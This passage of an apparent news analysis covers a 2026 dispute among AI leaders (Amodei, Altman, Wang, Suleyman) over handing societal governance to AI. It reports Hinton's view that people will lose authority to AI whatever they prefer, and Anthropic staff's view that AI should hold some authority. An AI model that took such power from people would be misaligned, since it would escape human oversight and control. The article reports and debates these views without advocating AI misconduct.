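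Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

Most of the remarks Mills quotes fit that distinction, though distributing an economy's resources looks a lot like governing. The distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice, because if AI systems separately decide who gets a loan, which patients to treat first and what research to fund, they will end up making much of a society's policy without anybody having handed over power. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a similar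 fear, that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand the systems that control their world.

Other leaders supported human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning they repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

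The Anthropic employees in Mills's report think people should hand some authority to AI because AI will use it better, while Altman and Wang think people should keep it. Hinton expects people to lose that authority whatever they prefer, and wants to make sure the AI that takes over is kind. If he is right that people will lose it, saying that humans must stay in charge achieves little unless companies also avoid building systems that people can't control. Altman and Greg Brockman moved in that direction five days after Amodei's reply, when they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.
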